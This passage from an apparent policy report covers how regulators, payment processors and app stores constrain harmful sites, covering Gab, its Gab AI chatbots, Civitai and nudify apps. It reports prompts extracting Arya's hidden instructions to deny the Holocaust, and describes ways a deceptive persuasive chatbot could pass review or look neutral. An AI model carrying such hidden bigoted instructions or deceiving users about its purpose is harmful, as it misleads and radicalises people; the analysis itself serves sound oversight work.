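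The Act also lets Ofcom ask a court for "business disruption measures", which may require other companies to withdraw their services from a site or block it in the UK. Ofcom came close to using them against a suicide forum in the United States, which it fined £950,000 in May 2026. The forum then closed the remaining gaps in its block on British visitors. In July Ofcom (2026) said it no longer had legal grounds for an order, because the Act requires continuing non-compliance and an unpaid fine does not count. It added that no British court could use these measures to close a site worldwide.

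Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms 12 days after Sorrenti's campaign began. In 2023, Vu and colleagues predicted that a regulator going from court to court would move far more slowly than the companies did. Ofcom opened its investigation of the suicide forum in 2025 and ended it in 2026 with a block that visitors can get round by using a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location.

### What a web-based chatbot shares with the forum

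Vu and colleagues allow that the 2022 refusals, which cut the forum in half, might count as a success if the aim was to hurt it, but call them a clear failure if the aim was to close it. I would expect a similar loss to matter more for a persuasive chatbot. Harassment can continue with a committed core, and half of the forum's core stayed. Propaganda and recruitment depend on undecided people, who are more like the casual users who left.

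A chatbot on a web page needs a domain name, a host and carriers, just as Kiwi Farms did. It is easier to move, because a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, compared with the forum's seven terabytes. It is also harder for carriers to block. They could single out Kiwi Farms because Null ran his own network, but the four people behind the history tutor would probably rent a server whose address belongs to a large cloud company. A carrier could not easily block that company's addresses without cutting off other customers.

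Flooding is probably a greater danger to a chatbot than to a forum. Generating a reply takes far more computation than sending a stored page, so a fairly small flood of questions could overwhelm the server. The operator could copy Null's puzzles, but Null's other remedy, owning the hardware, would be expensive for a popular chatbot that needs specialised processors. Nobody will attack the tutor, though, until people know what it is. If a campaign did expose it, the publicity would do more harm than an attack. Publicity sent curious visitors to Kiwi Farms, but the tutor works only on people who believe it is neutral.

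An operator can avoid almost all of these layers by distributing the chatbot as a download. The model and its hidden instructions then run on the user's own computer, so no registrar, host, protection firm or carrier can interrupt the conversation. Companies can act only against the places that offer the file, and users need only one surviving copy. But most casual visitors won't bother to find the file and install it, so the operator would lose much of the same kind of audience that Kiwi Farms lost when companies refused to serve it in 2022. The operator also couldn't see the conversations unless the program sent messages back, which would require a server again. Without one, the recruiter who poses as a counsellor could not read what a teenager had confided or arrange a meeting.

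## Gab, 2018 to 2026: a banned social network that became a chatbot company

Of the sites that companies have refused to serve, Gab most resembles the operator of a persuasive chatbot, because it later launched dozens of them. Andrew Torba and a partner founded it in 2016 as a social network that would leave up almost anything legal in the United States. It attracted white nationalists, conspiracy theorists and people banned from Twitter or Facebook. Its parent company took the name Gab AI Inc. in 2016 but had no chatbot to sell until 2024. In the meantime, Torba had to replace nearly every kind of supplier a website needs.

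### Six days offline

Gab was running short of suppliers before most people had heard of it. Apple had repeatedly rejected its app for "objectionable content", and Google had removed it from the Play Store for hate speech. In August 2018 Microsoft, which hosted the site, threatened to suspend it over two antisemitic posts. The posts came down, but Microsoft and Gab still ended their contract on 30 September.

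On 27 October 2018 Robert Bowers murdered 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh, shortly after posting a threat on Gab. Fortune (2018) reported the next day that PayPal, Stripe and the hosting company Joyent had suspended the network. GoDaddy, its registrar, dropped it too.

| Service | Who refused | What Gab used instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| App stores | Apple and Google, before the attack | Its website, and an Android app that users installed by hand |
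| Hosting | Microsoft in September 2018, Joyent in October | Sibyl System, a Norwegian host, from early November |
| Domain name | GoDaddy in October | Epik, from 3 November |
| Card payments | PayPal and Stripe, after the attack | Cheques by post, and a small card processor for part of early 2019 |
| Cryptocurrency payments | Coinbase and BitPay in November | BTCPay Server, software that Gab could run itself |

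*What Gab had lost by the end of 2018, and what it used instead.*

Gab was back online after six days. Fortune (2018) reported that Epik's founder, Rob Monster, agreed to register the domain because he thought Gab was a victim of "digital censorship", though he said he hoped it would tread wisely. Sibyl charged $1,175 a month to host the site. Torba could replace his registrar and host within a week because he needed only one willing seller of each, and sellers who accept such customers tend to advertise it.

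### Cheques by post

Card payments were much harder to replace. In December Gab AI (2018) filed an offering circular with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In this document, which a company must give to people it invites to buy shares, Gab reported that two payment processors had left, on 27 October and 7 November, that it had found no other, and that subscription payments had fallen by about 90 per cent. The figure is Gab's own, but a company asking for money has little reason to exaggerate a loss. Gab gave a different account of Stripe, which it said had left over adult content that Gab did not allow anyone to sell.

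Subscriptions had been growing quickly. Revenue in the first half of 2018 was $133,408, about five times that of a year earlier, but Gab lost $160,454 in those six months. The circular contained a warning of substantial doubt that the company could keep going for another year.

Gab turned to cryptocurrency, but Coinbase refused it. Torba announced BitPay as the replacement on 20 November, and BitPay banned Gab the next day, according to BREAKER's *Rejected by Coinbase and BitPay, Gab Finally Lands a Crypto Payment Processor* (2018). Gab then adopted BTCPay Server, free software that merchants run on their own computers. Its creator, Nicolas Dorier, said he had no way to ban anyone from using it.

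Gab found a way to take bitcoin payments that nobody could block, but its members didn't much want to use it. A man who identified himself as "Tom from Gab" told the software's other users that the community was "mostly normie/boomers", for whom bitcoin was "scary". Gab asked supporters to mail cheques to a P.O. box in Pennsylvania. A fraudster who hopes to avoid the banks by using cryptocurrency has the same difficulty with similar victims, unless they already own some.

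In January 2019 Gab found a card processor, a Michigan firm called 2nd Amendment Processing. Talking Points Memo's *Gab Links Up With Fringe Gun Rights Site Amid Backlash* quoted the firm as saying it would try to help any business operating legally. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which tracks extremist groups, reported in *Gab's Payment Processor Run by Felon* that the firm's founder had pleaded guilty in 2007 to obtaining property by deception and passing bad cheques, and had since changed his name. Dougherty and Hayden (2019), in *Gab Moves to Withdraw SEC Filing Amid Growing Financial Challenges*, noted that the firm's card service had disappeared from the site without explanation by late March. Gab was back to cheques and cryptocurrency five months after the attack.

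Small investors who liked the cause replaced some of the lost income. In 2017, 1,000 people bought about $1 million of Gab's securities through StartEngine, a brokerage that sells shares online, and another 1,900 did the same in 2018. That money kept the company running, according to SPLC's *How Gab Has Raised Millions Thanks to This Crowdfunding Company* (2019). StartEngine could have refused Gab, as the processors had. The December circular was for a further sale of up to $10 million, but Torba withdrew it on 22 March 2019 and said Gab would look for capital elsewhere.

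### Building its own services

The circular also included a plan to spend $1.1 million over 12 to 18 months on Gab's own infrastructure, so that no host could shut it down again. According to The Forward, Gab eventually built a cloud service and server farm, an encrypted messaging app, a video site, an advertising system and GabPay, a payment service that Torba promoted as an alternative to PayPal. Such a service still needs a bank to move dollars.

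Gab also tried to get around the app stores. In July 2019 it rebuilt its network on Mastodon, free software for running social networks, so that members could reach it through Mastodon apps already in Apple's and Google's stores. The makers of at least two popular Mastodon apps responded by blocking Gab's addresses.

Gab gained many new members when Amazon shut Parler down in January 2021, but its audience has always been hard to measure. In December 2018 Gab reported 835,000 registered accounts, about 200,000 of which had logged in within the past 30 days. In January 2019 the analytics firm Storyful counted 19,526 usernames that posted during one week. People who read without posting explain part of the difference. SPLC reported that an employee of Sibyl thought Gab's numbers were inflated, which Sibyl denied.

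### Arya's instructions

Gab opened its chatbot service, Gab AI, in January 2024. A month later it offered 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, according to Gilbert in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*. The default character was Arya.

Arya output its hidden instructions, a list of opinions in plain English, in response to prompts designed to extract them. It was to hold that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a fraud, that vaccines are bad and that the 2020 US election was rigged. It was also to treat as credible the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory in which elites deliberately replace white populations with immigrants. Chatbots sometimes invent such lists in response to these prompts, but Arya's answers about the election and the climate matched this one.

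Writing these instructions required no training data, no specialised processors and hardly any skill. Gab probably made its other characters the same way, by putting short instructions on top of a fairly ordinary model. WIRED found that Gab's left-wing characters, including a trans rights activist called Dakota and one called Far-Left Helen, denounced Torba and his platform fluently. They would probably have done this less well if Gab had trained its own politics deeply into the model.

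It is unclear which model that was. *Gab AI* (2025), an article by the Foundation to Combat Antisemitism (FCAS), an American campaign group, says that Gab trained the model on posts from Gab's own network, but the next paragraph says that nothing is public about how Gab trained it. Knowing the model would show whether anyone outside Gab could switch Arya off, because the supplier of a closed model could do so but the developer of an open-weight model could not.

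Users could also create their own characters with whatever bias they liked. Gab, which had itself been refused service, could therefore supply chatbots to other operators, who would never have to deal with a model hub or a host. The four people planning the history tutor could have set it up on Gab in a few minutes, though they would have had trouble passing it off as neutral at a Gab address.

Other notorious sites were also working on chatbots, with worse results. In early 2024, 8kun, the renamed 8chan, was training one on its own posts. Only paying subscribers could use it, and the answers made public were nearly incoherent. Users of 4chan had altered a copy of Meta's Llama in 2023. Gab did better than 8kun partly because it didn't try to teach a model to talk like its members.

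### Torba's defence

Torba did not deny that Gab had shaped its chatbots' opinions. He told WIRED that the platform was unbiased and uncensored because it offered many views, including ones that dispute mainstream accounts, and that people clearly wanted it. In his view, the large companies' chatbots share their makers' left-wing bias, and the companies' concern for safety has made the chatbots useless.

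He had defended the social network in much the same way. Gab told investors in 2018 that Microsoft had demanded the removal of speech protected by the First Amendment. After the Pittsburgh attack, it argued that people who cannot express themselves in words will do so through violence.

Holocaust denial is legal in the United States, so this is a good answer to an American prosecutor but a weaker one to a company, which can usually decline a customer whose business is lawful. Gab's critics mostly object on grounds other than legality. Paweł Sawicki, a spokesman for the Auschwitz Memorial, told WIRED that platforms carrying Holocaust denial spread harmful falsehoods and disrespect the victims. Adam Hadley, who runs the counter-extremism group Tech Against Terrorism, warned that people would use such chatbots for radicalisation, and wanted better moderation and new laws.

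Torba's point about choice also applies better to some characters than to others. Someone who picks Hitler from a menu knows roughly what to expect, but someone who opens Gab AI and starts typing gets Arya, whose instructions Gab had not published. Torba has since been more open about Arya's politics, boasting in a 2025 email to users that it was the only model to test consistently as right-wing. Its users are therefore less deceived than the tutor's would be. Arya is a borderline case of a malicious persuasive chatbot because the deceit is slight, and Torba and his critics disagree about whether its purpose is harmful.

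### Answering strangers on X

For its first 18 months, Gab AI mostly served people who sought it out. On 12 July 2025, Gab's automated account on X began answering anyone who tagged it in a post, just as Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI, already did. Four days earlier, Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and Torba used the scandal to advertise Gab AI.

FCAS counted more than 92,000 posts tagging Gab AI within a few weeks. The account answered 62 per cent of them, and its posts collected over 9 million impressions, or roughly 160 per reply. An impression is one display of a post, whether or not anybody reads it. People had tagged Grok in more than 44 million posts since March. Even allowing for the shorter period, Gab AI received a tiny share of such posts.

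About a quarter of the account's posts fell within the topics that FCAS monitors, which cover antisemitism, Jewish culture and Israel. FCAS treats this as evidence of steady hatefulness, but a post on these topics need not be hateful. Its examples are clearly hateful, though. The account disputed the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust and endorsed the great replacement theory.

FCAS worries most about the audience. Gab's own site caters to people who already share its views, while X puts Arya's replies in front of bystanders who may not know who made the chatbot. *MechaHitler and the New Age of Digital Antisemitism*, an analysis by the Combat Antisemitism Movement that The Jerusalem Post published, urges mainstream platforms to ban explicitly bigoted systems such as Gab AI, though it also calls Gab AI a fringe tool. Both points can be right, because X could keep Gab AI on the fringe more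 easily than any other company.

None of these counts measures whether anyone changed their mind. A bystander on X sees one short reply to someone else, whereas Hackenburg's team moved people by 9 points in seven-turn conversations. People who tag Gab AI are often looking for confirmation of what they already think. WIRED mentions one case of chatbot-inspired violence, in which a man went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow after his AI "girlfriend" encouraged him, but it had nothing to do with Gab.

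Torba's figure for his audience is very unreliable. In February 2024 he claimed that Gab AI was gaining 100,000 users a week. When WIRED asked for evidence, he replied that he was the CEO and had told them the number. At that rate Gab AI would have gained over 5 million users in its first year, about as many as the social network had registered by 2022.

### Still taking money

In August 2025 Gab reported that it had again lost a payment processor. Days earlier, on 7 August, President Trump had signed an order against refusing customers for their politics, as Niche Gamer's *Trump signs executive order to contest payment processor censorship* reported.

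The loss did far less visible damage than the one in 2018. Gab AI's *Form C-AR* (2026), its annual report to the SEC, gives revenue for 2025 as $1.73 million, down 10 per cent from 2024. If the whole fall came after mid-August and income was otherwise steady, revenue in those last months was about a quarter lower than a year earlier. In 2018, Gab lost nine-tenths of its subscription payments. The comparison may slightly understate the recent damage, because in 2018 Gab spread each subscription's income over its term of up to a year. If it still does, some of the damage won't appear until the accounts for 2026.

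Gab's revenue of $1.73 million was more than 18 times what it earned in 2017, before any of the large processors had dropped it. Yet the company had only five employees, lost $73,094 over the year and ended it with $139,877 in cash, half as much as a year before. These figures cover all of Gab's business, but they give a rough idea of the chatbot's size. Gab spent $60,711 on the direct costs of everything it sold, which in its early accounts included hosting and software fees. If those costs also include fees for AI models, the chatbot cannot have been serving many paying customers.

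It is hard to tell how much the refusals kept Gab small. Parler returned to Apple's store within months and still shrank, so networks of this kind may stay small whichever companies serve them. The clearest effect was on Gab's finances in the months after October 2018, when its subscription payments collapsed and its plans for growth depended on selling shares. Despite the refusals, Torba could pay a handful of staff for the next seven years, and they were enough to launch 91 chatbots.

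### A place in Apple's store

Apple, which had kept Gab's social network out of its store for years, listed Gab AI in 2026. MWM (2026), a site that copies store listings, dates the app to 26 February. By June, Gab was advertising the app as a general assistant that wrote emails, made images and videos, and searched the web. The app's store description did not mention politics or Arya.

Apple's reasons are not public, but the difference between the two products may explain the decision. Apple's reviewers could search the social network for slurs, as they did with Parler, and reject it for what they found. A chatbot has no posts to search, and it responds normally to ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe. To see the problem, a reviewer would need to know that Arya was there and what to ask it.

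One reviewer in the app store recommended Arya, which he called the flagship, to anyone tired of lectures, and wrote that this was the only AI he would let his children use. Another, who had lost his wife and his father within four weeks, described a half-hour conversation that had helped him with his grief and his faith. Nobody can verify these reviews, and they may not be typical. If they are genuine, some people were already confiding in Gab's app in the way that a recruiter posing as a counsellor would want. There may not have been many of them, since Gab AI had four ratings in Apple's Canadian store.

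A third reviewer had bought credits the day before and expected to buy more, so Gab could still take payments in 2026. If the purchase went through Apple's payment system, Apple was collecting card payments for a company that specialist processors had turned away. An app store listing can therefore replace both a company's way of reaching users and its way of charging them.

### Reselling other companies' models

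Gab's listing in June also offered access to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek without separate subscriptions. Llama and DeepSeek are open-weight, so Gab can run them itself. It can offer the other three only by sending customers' questions to the companies that own them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Gab doesn't say in the listing whether it buys access from those companies directly or through an intermediary that resells many models under its own account. If it uses an intermediary, the three companies might not know that Gab is a customer.

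The app automatically chooses a model for each request. A user could get help with a spreadsheet from Claude and an answer about the Second World War from Arya in the same window, and might trust both equally. Gab has not described how the app chooses, and there is no evidence that it steers political questions to Arya. But one of the best ways for an operator to make a persuasive chatbot look reliable would be to surround it with good answers on other subjects. The history tutor could do the same by sending algebra questions to a reputable model and answering only the history questions itself.

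OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore supply some of the answers that Gab's users read, whereas PayPal and Joyent could cut off Gab's income and its server but had no part in what its members wrote. A closed-model company would have to find Gab's account before it could close it, though, and the requests that Gab passes on are probably the harmless ones, since Gab can send Arya anything Torba wants answered his way.

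If all three refused, Gab would still have Llama and DeepSeek, and also Arya if it runs on an open model. But it would lose the part of the app that people uninterested in Torba's politics might pay for.

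## Civitai, 2025: a model-sharing site loses its card payments

Gab kept publishing what it liked after losing its card payments, but Civitai made some concessions. The company, based in Boise, Idaho, runs a hub for open-weight models that generate images. When its payment processor left in May 2025, it began deleting every model built to imitate a real person. Payment firms have this power over websites because of the way card payments work.

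### From the customer's card to the seller's bank

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, count at least five parties to every card payment. The customer types a card number into the seller's website, and the seller sends the number and the price to its own bank, called the acquiring bank. That bank passes the request through a card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the customer the card. The issuing bank can see the amount, the seller's country and a code for the type of business (5912 means a pharmacy). If it approves the payment, it sets the money aside and sends it to the acquiring bank about a day later. Many sellers also hire a payment processor to handle these messages. Some processors serve many small sellers through their own arrangement with a bank.

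Customers can dispute a card payment months later, and if the seller has vanished, the acquiring bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore charge riskier sellers more. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2 per cent of each sale for card service, while a seller of pornography or online medicines might pay 10 per cent or more. The bank often also holds back a tenth of a risky seller's income for 90 to 180 days. On those terms, the bank would be holding $30,000 to $60,000 at any time from a seller taking $100,000 a month, and the seller could lose all of it after a complaint of criminal activity.

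The card networks police the banks in turn. When a network receives a complaint about illegal sales, it warns the seller's bank, which must contest the complaint, stop the sales or face escalating fines (Krebs on Security, 2012). A bank that keeps offending can lose the right to open accounts for sellers. Because a bank earns only a small percentage from any one website, dropping a troublesome one is usually cheapest.

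The account also covers the entire business, so a processor that closes it over one part of a website cuts off card payments for the whole site. The seller can look for another bank, but that bank will have to follow the same two card networks' rules.

### Three banks behind the spam

Researchers first measured how much sellers depend on a few banks by studying junk email. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analysed nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam advertising medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. The researchers identified the advertised shops' registrars and hosts, then made more than 100 purchases to trace the payments. Payments for the 76 purchases with usable bank records went through only 13 acquiring banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95 per cent of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised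 them.

Registrars and hosts were concentrated too. A single Russian registrar had sold almost 40 per cent of the domain names. But a spammer could buy another name for under a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies. Levchenko and colleagues could not find anyone who would open a card account for such a seller in less than five days. Over four more months of orders, many of the shops changed banks, but only one bank was new to the researchers.

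The 95 per cent figure shows how few banks accepted these sellers, but not what would happen if those banks stopped. McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, could test that a year later because brand owners were by then making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks about the accounts that took the money. The team tracked 40 sales programmes (businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission) for two years, and recorded what happened to its next order after each account went out of use.

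| Next test purchase | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed, as did all later ones | 18% | 21% |

*What happened after a seller's card account went out of use, in the data of McCoy and colleagues.*

Most sellers who lost an account after a complaint found another bank, and they stopped taking cards only slightly more often than the rest. Medicine sellers stopped less often after a complaint (4 of 32 accounts) than without one (26 of 141). For pirated software, 6 of 16 accounts led to no further sales after a complaint, against 8 of 44 without one. These numbers are small, but messages within the trade also suggest that software sellers were struggling. One programme told its spammers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new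 bank. A forum member said the business was in decline, and a week later reported that every such programme had shut.

McCoy and colleagues credit the persistence of the software campaign, which targeted all the programmes and every new account they opened. Even sellers who survived could lose more than $1 million in income held back by their old bank when they were forced to switch. Some began demanding identity documents to keep out investigators posing as customers, and one spammer complained that only about a tenth of his orders were going through.

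### From an ultimatum to a ban

Civitai had much more to lose than a spammer. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) gives an estimate of 25 to 30 million visits to the site in August 2023, when it already hosted tens of thousands of altered models. Civitai sold memberships and Buzz, a currency that users spend to make images on the site, and shared some of the revenue with the people who uploaded models.

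Many of those uploads were adapters, small files that add one face, style or subject to a general image model. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 of them, about 15 per cent, imitated real people. Civitai had always forbidden users to make sexual images of people without their consent. But users could download one adapter for an actress's face and another for a sex act, combine them on their own computers and post the result elsewhere. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes watching people do this. He had been reporting on the practice since 2023 for the technology news site 404 Media, and Civitai's rules had done little to reduce it.

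According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told it in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. Civitai tried to satisfy them with narrower restrictions. That spring it banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis and several fetishes, as 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped uploaders from earning money from models that imitate real people and made those models harder to find.

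This wasn't enough, and on 20 May Civitai announced that its processor would stop serving it on 23 May. The processor left on the 22nd without warning. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) attributed the decision to a policy of treating AI image sites as high-risk and denied that users' actions were to blame. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Maiberg's reporting, although the processor has never publicly given its own account.

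On the 23rd Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people. It cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed and which makes platforms liable for non-consensual sexual images made with AI. But it also called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish the removal within the week. The laws may have made a ban likely eventually, but the search for a new payment processor explains why Civitai announced it the day after the old one left.

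### Half the buyers

Civitai had promised to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within about a week and card payments again the next month. In October the main site still did not accept cards. It had tried gift cards and several kinds of cryptocurrency payment, and the number of people buying Buzz had fallen from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September.

The loss of cards explains only part of that fall. Before the cut-off, Civitai urged its customers to buy a year's membership or a large stock of Buzz, and anyone who did had little reason to buy more in September. Others probably left because the models they wanted had gone. Even so, Civitai kept nearly half its buyers without card payments, whereas Gab lost about nine-tenths of its subscription payments in 2018. Civitai's customers were probably more comfortable with cryptocurrency than Gab's.

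Civitai never accepted the original demand. In August 2025 it opened Civitai Green, a view of the site that filtered out sexual material, and on 13 October it turned Green into a separate service with its own currency, which customers could buy by card through Stripe. The main site kept its adult content and went without card payments. The same announcement described planned software that would let thousands of communities run their own versions of Civitai, so that no payment company or government could close them all. Those separate sites would be much harder to police than a single hub.

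Tensor.Art, a similar site to which many Civitai users had moved their models, then said on 11 July 2025 that it would restrict pornography and depictions of celebrities within 72 hours. It blamed requirements from card organisations and regulators, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025). It also switched off the tool that copied models from Civitai, which it said had drawn it into the controversy. It described these steps as temporary.

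### Five thousand files called "Test model"

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy. A reporter looked for copies using a list from Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, two researchers at the University of Zurich. 404 Media published his findings that summer in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Civitai's users had started an archive on the chat service Discord as soon as the first rule changes came, and they worked faster once they heard about the ban. They uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, some with a program that transferred files in batches. They gave each model a generic name such as "LORA" (the usual type of adapter) or "Test model", and its page didn't identify the person it imitated. To find a model, a user went to a separate website and typed in its old name, old address or hash,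 an identifier calculated from the file's contents. The site showed sample pictures and a link to the copy.

That is about a tenth of what Civitai removed, and probably an undercount, since the archivists were still working and some models had gone to other sites. But Civitai had blocked many models sooner than the archivists expected, and one archivist told Maiberg that thousands could no longer be saved. The surviving models were also harder to find. People who have heard of the archive can still use it to find a model of a particular actress, but searching Hugging Face for her name won't bring it up.

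Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules forbade nonconsensual sexual content but did not expressly forbid models that imitate real people. Some of the copies had plausible innocent uses. For example, a satirist might want the two models of Vladimir Putin. The payment firms that alarmed Civitai had also made no public demand of Hugging Face about these files.

There appears to be no later count of the copies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that some forbidden models stayed available after removals. A search of Civitai and Hugging Face for words common in the trade, such as "undress" and "teen", found more than 29,000 models. The words also included "realistic" and "girl", which will have matched many harmless models, and the search would have missed copies named "Test model".

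Civitai was still in business in late 2026. In April it made civitai.com the safe-for-work site and moved sexual material to a new address, civitai.red, largely because of payment processors, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, an advertisement by a competitor, describes civitai.red as taking only cryptocurrency. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's weekly updates, lists new features on both sites through November. One feature lets a creator give the same model a different title, description and cover picture on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com version for mature content, but the model files are the same on both sites. A payment processor looking at civitai.com may therefore think a model is more innocent than it is.

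### Washington changes sides

The American government once encouraged payment firms to refuse customers. Bridy (2015) recounts in *Internet Payment Blockades* that copyright and trademark owners had failed to get a law or court ruling making Visa and Mastercard enforce their rights, so the White House helped arrange a voluntary agreement. The test purchases that hurt the software pirates resulted partly from that agreement.

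Since 2025, the US government has instead discouraged payment companies from dropping customers. President Trump's order of 7 August 2025 opposes refusing customers over "political affiliations, religious beliefs, or lawful business activities". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, cited the order in letters to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. He warned them that cutting off a customer could lead to an investigation if it went against their own terms of service or the customer's reasonable expectations.

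The legal threat to processors is narrower than the order itself. A processor that clearly forbids sexual content in its terms, and applies the rule evenly, faces less legal risk. The order doesn't seem to have helped Civitai much. Two months later, the site wrote that it had approached every high-risk processor that would listen and that all of them had strict conditions. An openly political operator would have a stronger case and might well use it. If a processor dropped the four people behind the history tutor, they could complain that it had punished them for their conspiracist politics. The processor would want to show that it had acted because the tutor deceived users about what it was.

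People with no sympathy for Civitai's customers also complain about payment firms' refusals. In July 2025, under pressure from these firms, the game store Steam removed hundreds of sexual games. Itch.io, a smaller store popular with students and independent designers, hid from its search everything that creators or moderators had marked as sensitive, including *Consume Me*, a prize-winning game about its designer's teenage eating disorder. Naomi Clark, who chairs the NYU Game Center and had advised on the game, told 404 Media that nobody knew exactly what was forbidden, and that people in power could use the same method against gay and transgender creators (404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*). Itch.io admitted it was less able than Steam's owner to push back, according to PC Gamer's *Itch.io is 'actively reaching out to other payment processors'*.

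Clark objects partly because the demands are vague and partly because there is no one to appeal to. Both problems would be worse for chatbots. Most people can recognise a sexual picture of an actress, but a payment company would have to decide whether a chatbot that argues for a cause is deceiving its users or merely campaigning. A small company that feared losing its account would probably ban anything borderline, as Itch.io did.

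### Who would feel a refusal

Within five months of the ultimatum, payment firms had got a large part of what they wanted from Civitai, which two years of bad publicity had not achieved. They succeeded because Civitai was a legitimate business that relied on card sales and hoped to get them back. This is much more true of some operators of persuasive chatbots than of others.

Losing card payments would not hurt a propagandist who is funded by a sponsor and has no card sales. The history tutor's operators do want money, but they could collect donations for their movement through an ordinary web page that never mentions the tutor. The payment processor would see a small political group taking donations.

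A paid chatbot, such as Gab's, is much closer to Civitai because its operator needs monthly payments from people who mostly pay by card. Gab's revenue in 2025 shows that such a business can survive losing a processor. An operator might avoid the loss altogether by copying Civitai's split. He could put a harmless assistant on a site that takes cards and the extremist characters on one that doesn't.

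Fraud depends on payment more than any other use does, but not always on cards. If a chatbot sold worthless investment courses by card, the spam studies would apply almost directly. An investigator could pose as a victim, pay, see which bank took the money and complain. Disputed payments would mount up quickly, because the victims get nothing for their money. The spam pharmacies took care to deliver their pills partly to avoid such disputes. A fraudster who thinks ahead will ask for a bank transfer or cryptocurrency instead. A bank transfer involves no acquiring bank, and only the victim's bank or the recipient's can stop it, usually one payment at a time. A chatbot may also be better than the pharmacies at screening out investigators, since it can talk to someone for weeks before it mentions money.

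Refusing to process a hub's payments would do less against language models than it did against models of real people. Each deleted file imitated one person, so if nobody had saved the adapter for a minor YouTube personality, someone had to make it again before abusing her likeness. An operator who wants to spread propaganda needs only one uncensored language model, and nearly any will do. If nine in ten disappeared, as the models of real people may have at Civitai, it would hardly affect him.

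Pressure from card processors would work better on companies that rent computing to operators. An inference provider with thousands of paying customers would quickly drop one to keep its card account, as Civitai dropped its celebrity imitations. But someone would first have to tell the processor about that customer. Civitai's catalogue was public, and its models of real people nearly always carried the person's name, whereas an inference provider's customer list and the conversations its machines produce are private.

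## Undressing apps and Grok, 2026: enforcement in the Apple and Google stores

Payment firms could stop Civitai's card sales, but people could still visit the site. On a phone, Apple and Google usually control both how users find an app and how they pay for it. In 2026 they came under pressure to use that power against "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image. Both companies had already banned such apps, and anyone could check for a breach in about a minute, so these should be the easiest harmful AI products for the stores to keep out.

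### Getting into the stores, or going round them

Developers submit an app to Apple's store with a description, answers to questions that set its age rating, and a working login for the reviewer. Apple checks every app and update against published rules, and developers can appeal a rejection. Apple states on its *App Review* page that it completes 90 per cent of reviews in under 24 hours. Google Play also reviews apps. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, written for Google, Aquino (2026) reports that the company repeatedly tests generative AI apps after approval and requires developers to give reviewers access to features behind a paywall.

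Apple's *App Review Guidelines* prohibit pornography, demeaning comments about race or religion, and hidden features. Google Play goes further on undressing apps by banning any app that claims to see through clothes, even as a joke.

A developer can avoid store enforcement by using a web page, which opens in the phone's browser and needs no approval. Apple recommends the web to anyone who dislikes its rules. Android phones have long let people install an app from a downloaded file, as Gab's members did after Google removed the Gab app. In the European Union, iPhone developers can distribute apps through rival marketplaces or their own websites, and in Japan through rival marketplaces.

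Apple still checks the apps that take these other routes, but against a shorter list of rules, which keeps those on hidden features and false information and drops those on pornography and demeaning content. So Apple could reject an openly racist chatbot from the App Store, and its operator could still offer it to Europeans as a download from a website. The history tutor that conceals its cause would break the rules on either route.

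### Three audits of a banned product

*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (January 2026) is a report by the Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group that regularly criticizes large technology companies. Researchers searched both stores for "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, plus dozens more apps from a list the broadcaster CNBC had supplied. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist, then asked image and video generators to undress them and "face swap" apps to put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features. Where an app had none, they relied on the templates shown on its home screen.

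They found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both. One of them, DreamFace, turned a two-sentence prompt into a video of a woman taking off her top, although its terms forbade explicit content. Apple had rated it suitable for ages nine and up.

Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps (the project counted 27), and Google removed 31. That left about 20 in Apple's store and 24 in Google's. Apple warned some of the remaining developers that it would remove their apps if they didn't fix them.

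In April the project searched again and found 46 apps in Apple's store, 18 of which could undress people, and 49 in Google's, 20 of which could, according to Android Authority (2026). Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) describes how the stores led people to these apps. When a researcher typed "AI NS", Apple's search box suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and several of the top ten results for that phrase were nudify apps. Both stores also ran ads for such apps. Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026) reported that Apple then removed 15 apps and contacted the developers of six others.

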